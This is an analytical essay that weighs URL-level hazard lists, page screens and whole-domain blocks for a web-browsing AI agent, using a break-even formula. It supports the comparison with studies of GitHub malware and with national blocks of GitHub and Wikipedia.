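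Computer security researchers have faced the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

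Alarm fatigue is a serious objection to the screen if a person has to review each of its 10,094 refusals. It matters less if the agent goes on to the next search result. The user then loses 1 percent of the harmless pages on the host, whereas the domain-level entry would block all of them. The screen's low precision doesn't change that comparison.

A page screen also changes the break-even point. The domain-level entry stops only five more hazardous pages than the screen and withholds 989,901 more harmless ones. If other sites replace half of those harmless pages, the domain-level entry is better than the screen only when *H/b* exceeds about 99,000. Compared with the URL list, the screen stops 15 more hazardous pages and withholds 9,999 more harmless ones, so with the same replacement rate it is better once *H/b* exceeds about 333. On these inputs, the screen is therefore the best of the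 three options when *H/b* is between about 333 and 99,000, and the domain-level entry is the best only above 99,000.

The developer could also combine the URL list with the screen. If the screen caught 95 percent of the 20 pages that the list misses, only one would get through, and the threshold for the domain-level entry would rise to about 495,000. This estimate is optimistic, because the list and the screen may well miss the same pages.

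### When harms do not add up page by page

The model counts 20 missed pages as 20 times as harmful as one, but if the pages are copies of the same method, the first does nearly all the harm. Suppose a host has three copies, and the URL list misses each with a probability of 20 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is about 49 percent. If the method is instead split across three pages, all of them necessary, the chance that all three get through is 0.8 percent. A list with the same coverage is therefore much less effective against an easily copied document than against a method in several parts. Developers need to know how often people copy the hazardous items on a host, which the coverage figure alone does not show.

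Coverage also weights all hazardous pages equally. Suppose 5 of the 100 hazardous requests account for 90 percent of the harm. A URL list that stops 80 requests, including those five, prevents about 98 percent of the harm, and the threshold for the domain-level entry rises to about 237,000. A list that stops 80 requests but misses those five prevents about 8 percent, and the threshold falls to about 5,500. People who compile a list would probably look for the worst documents first, which favours the URL list. But the worst document on a host may be new, or have a title that doesn't reveal the hazard. A developer with limited time would do better to check the list against a few especially dangerous methods than to add more entries.

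### Whether hazards cluster in accounts

In the 2020 count of malware on GitHub, few accounts had many malware repositories, and later evidence is mostly consistent with this. If a few accounts did publish most of the hazardous pages, a URL-level entry for each account would also cover its later posts, and the list would need few other entries.

Tania, Masud and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Creating Malware Repositories on GitHub and Why?*, repeated the 2020 search and classification in late 2022 and found 16,726 malware repositories by 14,267 authors. Only about 15 percent of the repositories therefore came from an author who already had one in the collection. Listing known accounts as well as individual repositories could catch at most roughly that share.

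Account entries would also block harmless work. Tania and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the authors from their profiles, and it classed 7,574 of them, more than half, as benign, mostly people in security research and education. In a sample of 200 authors, its labels matched those of human experts 86 percent of the time. About 13 percent of the benign authors had more than 100 public repositories, and an account entry would block all of an author's repositories because of one.

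People who distribute malware on GitHub have a reason to spread it across many accounts. SecurityWeek's *Network of 200 GitHub Repositories Used for Malware Infection* reports a 2026 campaign that the security company Socket found, with 222 repositories across 190 accounts. *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub*, an independent developer's account from the same year, describes about 10,000 repositories, all with different contributors, that copied other people's projects and added a link to a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. GitHub deleted the repositories on the developer's published list, but others that the same script found later were still available after 14 days.

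That script worked because the repositories followed a common pattern, such as a recent edit to the introductory file that added a link to a zip archive. A list of 10,000 exact URLs went out of date within weeks, while searching for the pattern still found new cases. Hazardous biology or chemistry could be more clustered than malware, because a scientist who posts a dangerous protocol without thinking of it as dangerous has no reason to scatter it across accounts, but there is no good evidence either way.

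### The labour of keeping a URL list

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online, shows what a well-run URL list takes. According to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, the list included 260,699 different addresses during 2025, with an average of 1,212 added each day. It held an average of 6,923 at a time, which implies that an address typically stayed on it for roughly six to ten days. IWF attributes the list's accuracy to its precise addresses and claims that it never overblocks a legitimate website. The imagery is illegal, and trained staff confirm each case. By contrast, a list of dangerous technical content would need specialists in several sciences, and they would often disagree.

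One document can need many entries. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of how well agents do AI research, blocked 160 addresses for five tasks, or about 32 for each, evidently to keep the agents from looking up published solutions. Only 57 were on arXiv and 16 on GitHub. The rest included conference proceedings, authors' own pages, and 31 mirrors and archives. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), another test of agents, blocked address patterns that led to the answers, but because the list might not be exhaustive, a language model also audited all 60 runs for signs that the agent had obtained them. Both lists cover material that the researchers knew well and could search for by title, whereas a hazard list has to cover documents that its compilers have never heard of.

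Long lists also accumulate entries that do nothing. EasyList, a volunteer-maintained list of rules for ad blockers, grew from several hundred rules to more than 60,000 in nine years. *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (2019) reports that 90 percent of its rules for blocking page elements were not useful. The original study, *Who Filters the Filters* (2018), found that a small subset of the rules gave more than 99 percent of the benefit, and recommends regular pruning. Pruning a hazard list by frequency of use would be dangerous, since an entry that stops one request in five years may be the most important on it.

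The model can include this labour as a fixed cost of the URL list, as *On Modeling the Costs of Censorship* (2014) does for government filters by adding the costs of building and running them. If upkeep for the million requests is equivalent to losing 100,000 harmless pages, the threshold falls from 25,000 to about 20,000. Because the same list can serve any number of requests, upkeep would hardly affect the threshold for a developer with a hundred million of them, but it could determine the better choice for a small laboratory running its own agent.

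Carelessly written narrow entries can also overblock. Turkmenistan's filter uses short text patterns, and *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (2023) found that a pattern aimed at a WordPress domain, `w.org`, also blocked `tensorflow.org`, the site of a widely used machine-learning library. The table's figure of zero harmless pages withheld by the URL list therefore assumes that each entry matches only the intended URL.

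### The case for listing the whole host

A domain-level entry is easiest to justify when the possible harm is catastrophic, the base rate is high, and nobody can compile a good URL list. If one page could help someone start a pandemic, *H* may be so large that no realistic number of lost pages outweighs it. A domain-level entry also covers pages that people upload later.

Coverage on reputable hosts can be far worse than the 80 percent in the example. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) checked Google Safe Browsing, which warns users of many browsers about dangerous sites, for PDF files that criminals had posted to lure people to harmful pages. Over 17 months, Google had listed 0.4 percent of the files' addresses. Nearly all of those were on hosts that the researchers couldn't identify by type, which suggested to them that Google took no action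 against such files on well-known, reputable domains. Google may have been reluctant to list parts of sites that millions of people use, and a company with fewer staff would find it even harder to list them precisely.

With a base rate of 1 in 100, coverage of 0.4 percent and substitutes for half of the harmless pages, the threshold falls to about 50. Many developers would accept the loss of 50 harmless pages to keep an agent from one page on making a toxin. The illustrative screen would raise the threshold to about 980, so the domain-level entry is justified only if the developer has no adequate screen or the harm is great enough to outweigh the loss of about 980 harmless pages.

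The argument from catastrophe also has no obvious stopping point. If *H* is large enough, the formula favours blocking GitHub, arXiv, the patent databases and eventually every site that anyone can write to. But a malicious person may still be able to open the same pages in an ordinary browser, which reduces *H* because the agent adds only the convenience of finding and combining the material. People who favour whole-host entries and people who don't disagree mainly about how much the agent adds, which the formula cannot settle.

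### A few large hosts account for most of the loss

A developer doesn't have to do this calculation for every site. *FilteredWeb* (Darer, Farnan and Wright, 2017), a study of Chinese censorship that is now mainly of historical interest, describes a tool that finds blocked pages by searching for them. The tool started from 44 domains known to be blocked in China, took the most distinctive words from their pages, and searched for those words on Bing. For each result, it sent a DNS query for the domain to addresses in China that do not run name servers. Only the censorship system could reply, so a reply showed that China blocked the domain. The tool then repeated the process with the newly found pages.

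After 54,000 searches and 1.1 million addresses, the tool had found 115,337 blocked addresses on 1,355 domains. Fifteen large domains had 95 percent of the blocked addresses, and the other 1,340 had about four each.

The result is closer to a measure of overblocking. Nearly all the pages that a search engine returned and a domain-level block withheld were on a few hosts. The tool tested whole domains, so it counted every page on a blocked host as blocked, whatever the page was about. It also searched only with words in the Latin alphabet, and search engines favour large sites. The result therefore does not show that 95 percent of the material China objects to is on 15 sites. *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024), which used a similar method, found that more than 70 percent of the addresses unreachable from Beijing and Shanghai were on domains already in its starting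 list, though it cautions that the starting list influenced which pages it found.

An agent that finds its pages through a search engine would probably show a similar concentration. If so, it loses a handful of pages when a small site is listed whole, and a developer could do the break-even calculation, and build a URL list or a screen, only for perhaps a few dozen large hosts.

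## Government blocks of GitHub and file-sharing services

Listing a whole host is hardest to justify when the host is large, useful and mostly harmless, and GitHub is the clearest example. At least five governments have cut off access to it since 2013, some on purpose and some by mistake, and a few have also cut off file-sharing services. They objected to political, extremist or pirated material, or to malware, rather than to dangerous science, and they worked through internet providers, which usually see only host names. The cases still help in judging hazard lists because outsiders recorded what each authority listed, what became unavailable and how the block ended.

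### China, January 2013

China's government apparently gave no public reason for blocking GitHub on 21 January 2013, though press reports linked the block to political content on the site. The censorship system returned false results when computers looked up GitHub's numeric address. This method blocks whole host names, so it can't leave individual pages accessible. GitHub described the block as at least partial, while GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, called it complete.

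China's block of GitHub lasted about two days. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, wrote on the social network Sina Weibo that it would cut Chinese programmers off from the world and make them less competitive. Users shared his post more than 80,000 times, and the block ended on 23 January. There is no sign that GitHub removed anything in return.

On 26 January, people in China who opened GitHub received a forged security certificate, which could have let whoever supplied it read their encrypted traffic. GreatFire suspected that the cause was a page on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing short texts, that listed the names and contact details of three people who had helped build China's censorship system. It argued that the censors tried interception because HTTPS kept them from blocking single pages. If GreatFire was right, the authorities wanted a narrower tool than the block of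 the whole site they had just used.

### Russia, December 2014

Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, objected to a text about suicide that seems to have been satire. A user had added it in March 2014 to a repository that otherwise held a software library for Windows, and several other users had copied the repository. A short block of GitHub on 2 October ended when the owner deleted the text after complaints from other users, but the text remained in the copies and in the repository's history. On 10 October, Roskomnadzor asked GitHub to remove the material and, by its own account, got no result.

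On 2 December several large providers, including Beeline, MTS and Megafon, blocked all of GitHub. Roskomnadzor wanted to block the text, its copies and a reposted blog entry, but the providers couldn't block those pages individually. By 5 December GitHub had withheld the pages from visitors in Russia and was trying to get access restored, so the block probably lasted only a few days. GitHub's public record of government requests began at this time, with Roskomnadzor's notices.

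### India, December 2014

India's block began when Mumbai's Anti-Terrorism Squad went to court after interrogating a 23-year-old Islamic State (ISIS) recruit, according to *Government blocks 32 websites to check ISIS propaganda* (Arora, 2015). Gadgets 360 reported that a magistrate ordered the urgent blocking of 32 websites on 10 November and that the squad sent its own request on 15 November. The Department of Telecommunications did not instruct internet providers until 17 December. The instruction became public on 31 December, when Pranesh Prakash of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bengaluru, posted it online.

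Of the 32 entries on the list, reproduced in *India blocks 32 Sites to fight the ISIS* (Paganini, 2015), 28 were whole websites, including the video site Vimeo, the text-sharing site Pastebin, the Internet Archive and several web hosting companies. Another was Gist's subdomain, `gist.github.com`. The other three were narrower: a tool called gist-it on GitHub, a project called Phorkie on the code host SourceForge, and a program called Text Paster on its maker's site. Earlier Indian lists had usually named specific pages (NDTV, *DoT Reportedly Orders Blocking of 32 Websites Including GitHub, SourceForge*, 2014).

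Officials seem to have compiled the list by looking for anything connected with pasting text, instead of starting from pages where they had found propaganda. None of the three narrow entries is a place where an ISIS supporter would post propaganda. Gist-it displays code from GitHub on other sites, Phorkie is software for running a text-sharing service, and Text Paster inserts stock phrases into documents.

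The list did not clearly include GitHub's main site, but some users lost access to it anyway. The entry for gist-it read `github.com (gist-it)`, and a provider that sees only host names could either block all of GitHub or ignore the entry. Srivastava (2014), in *Govt blocks 32 websites, including Vimeo and Github*, reported that companies that fail to comply with the blocking rules face fines and prison terms of up to seven years. Because the penalties applied only to blocking too little, providers had a strong reason to interpret unclear entries broadly.

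Enforcement was uneven. NDTV's reporters could open every listed site on their office connection and on two mobile networks, though many failed to load on the first attempt. Customers of other providers could not open GitHub at all.

The block ended in stages. On 31 December the communications ministry announced that it was restoring four sites, which OrissaPOST listed as Weebly, Vimeo, Dailymotion and Gist. The Hindu reported that a dozen sites had already been restored that day. On 2 January GitHub said that some users in India still couldn't open its main site, according to The Next Web's *India lifts blocks on GitHub, Vimeo, Dailymotion and Weebly* (2015). Other sites came back only on 7 January, according to DW's *#GOIBlocks* (2015). If providers acted as soon as they received the order, the longest outages lasted about three weeks or slightly more. On 25 February the minister told parliament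 that all 32 sites were available again.

### The Indian officials' reasons

The communications minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, defended the block in *Internet Security* (2015), a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. According to the police, ISIS supporters were using the sites for propaganda and to recruit young Indians. Many of the sites let people post anonymously. Posts appeared, disappeared and changed names, and individual pages had no visible address to identify them. One site offered encryption. The owners were also hard to reach, because all the sites were registered abroad and their published contact details were incomplete.

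Gulshan Rai, the head of CERT-In, the government's computer security team, argued, like Arora, that blocking individual addresses wouldn't work because of the "high mobility of content". A user could remove a post and paste it somewhere else. Rai also said that the government had earlier asked the sites to remove material and that they had ignored the request. An official quoted in *Govt bans Pastebin and Github, faces public outcry* (Agarwal, 2014) thought the government deserved praise for acting before the problem grew.

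This is a reasonable argument against listing individual URLs on an anonymous text-sharing site, and it applies to hazard lists too. It is a much weaker argument for blocking GitHub or the Internet Archive. At the time anyone could create a Gist without an account, so the complaint about anonymity was fair, but each Gist had its own address, and most code on GitHub was under a named account. Vimeo's videos also had fixed addresses. The officials' reasons fitted some of the 32 sites, but they applied them to all 32. The five weeks between the magistrate's order and the instruction to providers also weaken the claim of urgency, and would have been long enough to sort the sites into groups.

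Prasanth Sugathan, a lawyer at the Software Freedom Law Center, told Arora that terrorists could always use another site, so the block would mainly inconvenience ordinary users. If the harmful pages are that easy to replace, the case for a domain-level entry is weaker under the break-even formula. Prakash objected that the rules required secrecy and set no time limit on a block.

A security expert quoted by Agarwal wanted the government to block specific pages, and mistakenly claimed that it could do this by filtering DNS, the system that turns host names into numeric addresses. A DNS lookup contains only the host name, so DNS filtering can't single out a page. The government could have taken the narrower step of asking the sites to remove pages. The same expert conceded that GitHub often hosts malware, and compared the search for harmful content to looking for a needle in a haystack without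 knowing what the needle looks like.

### Turkey, October 2016

Turkey's government objected to the leaked emails of Berat Albayrak, a minister, which the hacker group RedHack had published. On 8 October 2016 the telecommunications authority ordered providers to block several file-sharing services, including Dropbox, Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. The next morning the monitoring group Turkey Blocks found that GitHub was blocked too, and the authority's published orders later confirmed it.

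The block also affected people who never meant to visit GitHub. Homebrew, which programmers use to install software, reported errors because it downloads from GitHub, and so did Font Awesome, a set of icons that many websites use. People at a startup event in Istanbul complained that they couldn't work. GitHub became available again after 18 hours.

GitHub counted no government takedown requests from Turkey in 2016, so the authority apparently blocked the site without first asking GitHub to remove the emails. According to one press account, RedHack had deliberately spread the emails over several services, expecting blocks that would draw attention to the leak. The block may therefore have helped the group it targeted.

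### Italy, October 2024

Italy blocked part of Google Drive by mistake through Piracy Shield, a system that the communications regulator, AGCOM, runs against illegal streams of live sport. Broadcasting rights holders submit host names and IP addresses, which internet providers must block within 30 minutes. On 19 October 2024 the system blocked `drive.usercontent.google.com`, the host name from which Google Drive delivers downloads, so people in Italy could no longer download any files from Drive.

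The block lasted several hours, and some users still had trouble the next day. It ended when AGCOM, the regulator, withdrew the entry without negotiating with Google. AGCOM kept a list of host names that the system must never block, but the blocked host name evidently wasn't on it.

A more careful check would have prevented this block, but no block of that host name could have targeted a single file, because all Google Drive users share it. Even if the piracy complaint was correct, the only way to withhold one file was to ask Google to disable it.

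### Indonesia and Russia in 2026

Indonesia made a similar mistake by blocking an IP address, an even cruder unit. Prayoga (2026), in *Akses GitHub Sempat Lumpuh 4 Jam, Komdigi*, reported that a government agency had complained of a malware attack on its network and asked the communications ministry to act against an IP address that the attackers seemed to be using. The ministry blocked the address, which GitHub's services also used. On 6 November 2026, users in Indonesia had trouble opening GitHub for about four hours, until the ministry's engineers removed the block. The ministry promised to review how it verifies addresses before blocking them. The attackers may have kept files on GitHub. If so, the agency had the right address, but the block was still far too broad.

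It is less clear what happened to GitHub in Russia in 2026. Meduza's *GitHub access deteriorates in Russia as internet regulator denies blocking* (2026) cites figures from OONI, a project that monitors internet censorship. Failed connections had averaged no more than 4 percent in the preceding weeks, then rose to 10 percent on 5 May and 16 percent on the next two days. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, denied blocking the site and said its own inspection had found no problem, according to Interfax's *Russia not blocking GitHub, specialists record no problems with access* (2026). Anton Gorelkin, a deputy in the Russian parliament, concluded that GitHub must be discriminating against Russians and urged developers to move their projects to Russian hosts, according to Открытые системы's *В Госдуме обвинили GitHub в дискриминации пользователей из России* (2026).

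On 14 July users in 33 cities complained that they couldn't open GitHub, and others reported trouble with Google and Apple the same morning. GitHub acknowledged a fault only in Codespaces, its online programming service, according to CNews' *В России внезапно перестал работать GitHub* (2026). Roskomnadzor again denied any restriction, according to Ведомости's *Роскомнадзор не ограничивал работу GitHub, Google и Apple* (2026). An expert quoted in The Insider's *В России начали ограничивать доступ к GitHub* (2026) suggested that Russia might be blocking parts of the content delivery networks that many sites share, disrupting GitHub as a side effect, but nobody has established the cause.

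The Insider also reported that Russia's register of banned material listed more than 130 individual GitHub pages, 61 of them added since the start of 2026, but not GitHub as a whole. In 2014, providers blocked the entire site over a handful of pages. As of May 2026, most connections to GitHub still succeeded despite the longer list, so listing a page no longer automatically leads providers to block the whole site. Either GitHub itself withholds many of the listed pages from Russian visitors, or many of the entries have no effect.

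### The loss that nobody counted

These cases show that authorities do block whole mixed-content hosts. The errors arose because a provider could see only the host name, an entry was unclear, many users shared one host name, or nobody checked who else used an address. The cases are much weaker evidence of how much users lose on average. Reporters cover a block when the site is famous and its users protest, so blocks of small hosts are rarely recorded. Nobody in these cases counted the pages people tried and failed to open.

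Governments lifted most of these blocks within hours or days, often after loud complaints from programmers, but a domain-level entry on a hazard list can stay in place indefinitely. An agent that receives nothing from GitHub will usually write its answer from other sources, and the user may never learn that a better source was missing. However, the agent can look for a substitute within seconds, and the user can still open GitHub in a browser. The failure of Homebrew in Turkey is probably the closest parallel, because an agent that writes software would run into the same errors if its sandbox enforced a domain-level entry for GitHub.

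### Whether a whole-site block wins removals

One argument for listing a whole host, whatever its share of hazardous pages, is that a host that ignores a request to remove one page may act when it loses a whole country's users. If the host removes it, the page disappears for everyone, including people who don't use an agent. The break-even formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that the list doesn't influence what the host holds.

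| Case | Narrower request before the block | Host's response to the block |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2013 | None known | No known removal |
| Russia, 2014 | Yes, according to Roskomnadzor | GitHub withheld the pages in Russia |
| India, 2014 | Yes, according to Rai | Some sites promised to remove propaganda |
| Turkey, 2016 | None in GitHub's count | No known removal |

Russia's block of GitHub is the best evidence that blocking a site works better than sending it a request. GitHub had not complied in the seven weeks after Roskomnadzor's request, but it withheld the pages within three days of the block. However, GitHub was only starting to develop a procedure for government requests at the time, and it now handles them without a block. The episode may therefore be better evidence that a block can push a host to create a procedure than that a block works better than a request once the procedure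 exists.

Narrow requests still fail sometimes. *Russia fines GitHub for failing to delete Navalny’s ‘Smart Vote’ endorsements* (Meduza, 2021) reports that a Moscow court fined GitHub 1 million rubles, about $13,600, in December 2021 for not deleting a list of candidates endorsed by opposition politician Alexey Navalny's team. Roskomnadzor went to court instead of blocking the whole site, as it had in 2014, perhaps because a block would have hurt Russian developers more than GitHub.

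The evidence is mixed on whether India's blocks led sites to remove the propaganda. The Next Web reported the ministry's statement that the sites it had contacted had agreed not to allow such material and to help remove it. Gadgets 360 inferred from the unblocking that the sites had taken the material down. GitHub can't have done so knowingly, because on 2 January, two days after the ministry announced that access would return, GitHub still did not know what content had caused the listing. It had tried to reach the government through several channels, and it asked for a transparent process for identifying unlawful content. BBC (2015) attributed the first four restorations to considerable public pressure.

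The minister's answer to parliament documents one success. After the block, propaganda reappeared on one of the sites, which promptly removed it without being asked. Officials had reached some of the owners through Twitter, and those owners had promised to cooperate. This supports the officials' case, but it also suggests that a message on Twitter might have worked before the block. Because the contact details were so incomplete, some of the earlier requests that Rai described may never have reached anyone.

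China's 2013 block of GitHub seems to have put pressure on the authorities rather than on GitHub, since the country's programmers needed the site more than it needed them. In March 2015 an attack flooded GitHub with traffic aimed at two projects that helped Chinese readers reach censored material. Researchers traced the attack to a system alongside China's censorship equipment, and GitHub believed it was meant to force the company to remove a class of content. This suggests that the 2013 block had not given the authorities much leverage.

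An AI developer would have less leverage than any of these governments. A national block takes users away from the host and usually becomes public, whereas a host may not notice that one company's agents have stopped visiting, or may welcome the lighter traffic. The host also couldn't learn from a private hazard list which page to remove, a problem GitHub complained of in India. The developer would have to report the page, and could do that without blocking the rest of the site. A report may be enough for material that GitHub's rules forbid. GitHub would probably refuse to remove dual-use code that its rules allow, and losing one developer's agents seems unlikely to change its mind.

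## Blocks of Wikipedia and studies of their effects

Researchers have measured what users lost when governments blocked Wikipedia, which nobody did for the GitHub blocks. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, publishes hourly counts of views for each article, so a sudden block is visible in the figures. Governments have blocked anything from one article to the whole site, and some have switched between narrow and broad blocks, so researchers can compare the two on the same host.

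### Blocks of single articles

Before 2015 a government could block individual articles, and several did. China sometimes blocked the whole Chinese edition between 2004 and 2008, for a few days to a few months at a time. After 2008 it blocked only articles on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and political activists, and left most of the edition open, including most articles on politics and history. This method could still overblock, because in 2012 a person who tried to open a sensitive article could lose access to all of Wikipedia for up to an hour.

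The British case involved the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that now claims its list of precise web addresses never overblocks a legitimate website. In December 2008, IWF listed one English Wikipedia article, about a 1976 rock album, because it judged the original cover image potentially illegal. To enforce this, the large internet providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few proxies, which checked each requested address against the list. Readers lost access only to that article, but a large part of Britain's visits to Wikipedia now came from a handful of IP addresses. Wikipedia's volunteer administrators often block IP addresses that vandalism comes from, and when they blocked the proxies, many people in Britain could no longer edit without an account. IWF removed the entry after four days, noting how long and how widely the image had been available.

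The entry was about as narrow as possible, and the equipment that enforced it caused the damage. A developer who sends all of an agent's requests through one proxy could have a similar problem if a host wrongly blocks the proxy as an abusive program.

Blacklisting an article can also draw readers to it. In April 2013 Russia's regulator, Roskomnadzor, blacklisted an article about cannabis, and the Russian Wikipedia announced this on Twitter. According to Moukine (2013), writing in The Moscow Times, the article's readership rose from about 400 views a day to more than 56,200. Volunteers then rewrote the article and removed sections on dosage and smoking devices, so the regulator got much of what it wanted, but only after the surge in readers. A private hazard list would not attract this attention, but a published one with exact addresses would give anyone looking for dangerous methods a convenient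 index.

### Iran's 963 blocked articles

The most thorough record of an article-level list comes from *Citation Filtered*, Nazeri and Anderson's 2013 report for the University of Pennsylvania's Iran Media Program. They took the page titles that Wikimedia publishes for the Persian edition and had computers inside Iran request the pages. The requests carried Wikipedia's host name but went to the researchers' own server. Iran's filter decided from the request alone, so it reacted as if the request were going to Wikipedia. If a request reached the server, the page was open, and if it didn't, the filter had stopped it. Wikipedia's own servers weren't involved, so a fault there could not be mistaken for censorship. The researchers ran the test in January 2013 and again in April and May.

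Iran was blocking 1,187 addresses, which led to 963 different articles. The largest groups were 403 articles on civil and political subjects, 189 on sex and 136 on religion. More than half of the blocked articles were biographies. The censors even blocked the article on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, presumably because it included criticism of him.

The Persian edition had about 317,000 articles, so the list covered about 0.3 percent of them. Readers ran into blocked articles much more often than this suggests. *Citation Filtered* cites an earlier finding by Small Media, a freedom-of-information group, that 15 of the 100 most viewed Persian articles were blocked. Of the 100 most disputed articles, measured by how often editors undid each other's changes, 31 were blocked. Malware on GitHub showed the same gap between a count of files and a count of requests. A base rate of 0.3 percent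 would have been far too low for Iran's censors to use in the break-even formula.

The filter used two methods, so the report allows a direct comparison of them. It blocked 871 articles by exact address and another 92 because their addresses contained one of 28 keywords, nearly all of them sexual terms or profanities. The researchers judged that 31 of these 92 articles, about a third, were neither sexual nor profane. The 31 included articles on Bikini Atoll, two Iranian villages, a footballer from Cameroon, and stearalkonium chloride, a chemical compound whose Persian name partly matches a sexual term.

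Few of the 871 articles seem to have been blocked by accident, although an outsider can't be sure what a censor intended. Blocking them precisely took some labour. The censors needed 985 exact addresses, because one article may have several when Persian writers spell a foreign name in different ways. A hazard list could save that labour by matching keywords in addresses, but chemical and biological names share many syllables, so this might well produce a similar proportion of mistakes.

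### Wikipedia's move to HTTPS in June 2015

Wikipedia began to support encryption (HTTPS) in 2011, and for a few years readers could use either the encrypted or the unencrypted version. HTTPS hides which article a reader requests, so a reader who chose the encrypted version could open any article on a government's blocklist. In May 2013 China blocked the encrypted version and left the unencrypted one open, so that it could keep blocking individual articles. Iran blocked the encrypted version only intermittently, so readers could easily get around much of its list of 963 blocked articles.

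In June 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation completed its move to encryption by redirecting every request to the encrypted version of the site. From then on, a government could block a whole Wikipedia host name but not a single article. It could still block one language edition and leave the others open, because each edition has its own subdomain.

| Block | What the government blocked | How long it lasted |
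|---|---|---|
| China, from May 2015 | Chinese edition | Still in force |
| Russia, August 2015 | Whole site, on some networks | Less than a day |
| Turkey, April 2017 | All editions | Two years and eight months |
| Venezuela, January 2019 | All editions | Six days |
| China, from April 2019 | All editions | Still in force |
| Iran, March 2020 | Persian edition | About a day |
| Myanmar, from February 2021 | All editions | Still in force |
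| Pakistan, February 2023 | All editions | Three days |
| Indonesia, February 2026 | The host name for logging in | Apparently still in force in April |

Apart from Indonesia's, the blocks in the table either ended within a week or lasted for years. Governments that reversed a block generally did so quickly, after the harm it caused had become obvious.

### Russia and Turkey

Russia was the first country to face the new choice over a single article. A court in Cherny Yar, a town of 8,000 people, had ruled that an article on charas, a form of cannabis, was illegal. The editors kept the text but moved it. Global Voices, a network of citizen journalists, reported that the address in the ruling now led to a list of seven meanings of the word, including a small island and a Central Asian grape, while the full article was available at a new address. A URL-level entry had gone out of date because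 somebody renamed a page. (Wikipedia also gives each page a number that stays the same when an editor renames it, which would be a better identifier for a hazard list.)

Roskomnadzor did not accept the move and on 24 August ordered providers to block the article. Because of HTTPS, some of them blocked all of Wikipedia. The security company Bitdefender, in *Wikipedia now censored in Russia*, put the share of providers that had to do this at almost 30 percent. Meduza's *Russia bans Wikipedia* (2015) reports that the regulator took the article off its blacklist as the blocking began. Vice reported that the block ended within a few hours. The article stayed on Wikipedia despite the threat of a national block.

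Turkey's block lasted much longer. On 29 April 2017 the telecommunications authority blocked every edition of Wikipedia, mainly over an English-language article that described Turkey as a sponsor of Islamic State and al-Qaeda. The Wikimedia Foundation refused to remove the passages. Punjab Kesari's *Wikipedia Ban* (2026) dates the Constitutional Court's ruling against the block to 26 December 2019 and the return of access to 15 January 2020.

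This block was broader than HTTPS required. The text was in the English edition, and the authority could have blocked only the English subdomain, but it also blocked the Turkish edition, which received about 90 percent of its views from inside Turkey. A government may block more than it technically has to, perhaps because one entry is simpler than several, and a developer could do the same for that reason.

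### China, Iran and Pakistan

From 2015 until late April 2019, China mostly blocked only the Chinese edition of Wikipedia. OONI's *China is now blocking all language editions of Wikipedia* (2019) shows that the block was then extended to every edition. OONI, a censorship-monitoring project, used volunteers' measurements from inside the country and also sent DNS queries for more than 2,000 Wikipedia host names. As in the *FilteredWeb* study, only the censorship system could answer these queries. It answered for every subdomain of `wikipedia.org`, including `doesnotexist.wikipedia.org`, which OONI had made up, so the block would also cover any edition added later. Of Wikimedia's other projects, only the Chinese edition of Wikinews was blocked.

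Iran's block was narrower than China's and missed part of its target. On 2 and 3 March 2020, OONI found the Persian edition blocked on six networks, possibly the first time Iran had blocked the whole edition (Xynou (2020), in *Blocking of Wikipedia in Iran*). But OONI's *Iran temporarily blocks the Farsi language edition of Wikipedia* (2020) records that the mobile version, which has its own host name, stayed open throughout, so anyone could read every Persian article by adding one letter to the address. A hazard list that names exact hosts could fail in the same way, while one that covers all subdomains could, like China's, block far more than its compilers had considered.

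Pakistan's government came closest to admitting that blocking all of Wikipedia was a mistake. The telecommunications regulator blocked the site on 3 February 2023 over material it considered blasphemous. Three days later the prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, ordered access restored after a committee of ministers concluded that blocking the entire site was not a suitable way to restrict some objectionable content, and that the unintended consequences outweighed the benefits.

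### Indonesia and Russia in 2026

On 25 February 2026, Indonesia's communications ministry blocked `auth.wikimedia.org`, the host name through which users log in, because the Wikimedia Foundation had not registered as an online service provider. The dispute did not concern the content of articles. Diff's *Indonesia Blocks Editor Access* (2026), published on the Wikimedia community's news site, calls this the first government block aimed at editors. More than 3,700 active editors could not log in again once their sessions ended, while readers in Indonesia, who open the Indonesian edition more than 193 million times a month, were unaffected. The ministry could block editing without blocking reading because Wikimedia uses a different host name for each. Several of the products described earlier are meant to stop an agent from posting or uploading, and an entry of this kind would do that without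 limiting what the agent can read.

Russia may have blocked Wikipedia again. On 28 August 2026 the site stopped opening for many users, mostly in Moscow and St Petersburg, although it still worked through a VPN. Vesti.az's *В России перестала открываться «Википедия»* quotes Mikhail Klimarev, the head of a Russian internet freedom group, who called it a block, but Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, had announced nothing. *Штрафы, фейки и блокировки* (Ветохин, 2026) reports that Russian courts were still fining the Wikimedia Foundation in November for refusing to delete pages.

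According to the same Vesti.az report, in 2023 Valery Fadeev, the head of the presidential human rights council, proposed blocking Wikipedia completely, and the Kremlin answered that Russia first needed a full equivalent of its own. The break-even formula includes the share of harmless needs that other sites can meet, and the Kremlin evidently thought this share was too low.

### The Berkman Klein study of censorship before and after HTTPS

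Clark, Faris and Heacock Jones (2017) concluded in *Analyzing Accessibility of Wikipedia Projects Around the World*, a study for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that there was less censorship of Wikipedia in June 2016 than before the change of June 2015, which left censors to choose between blocking everything and blocking nothing.

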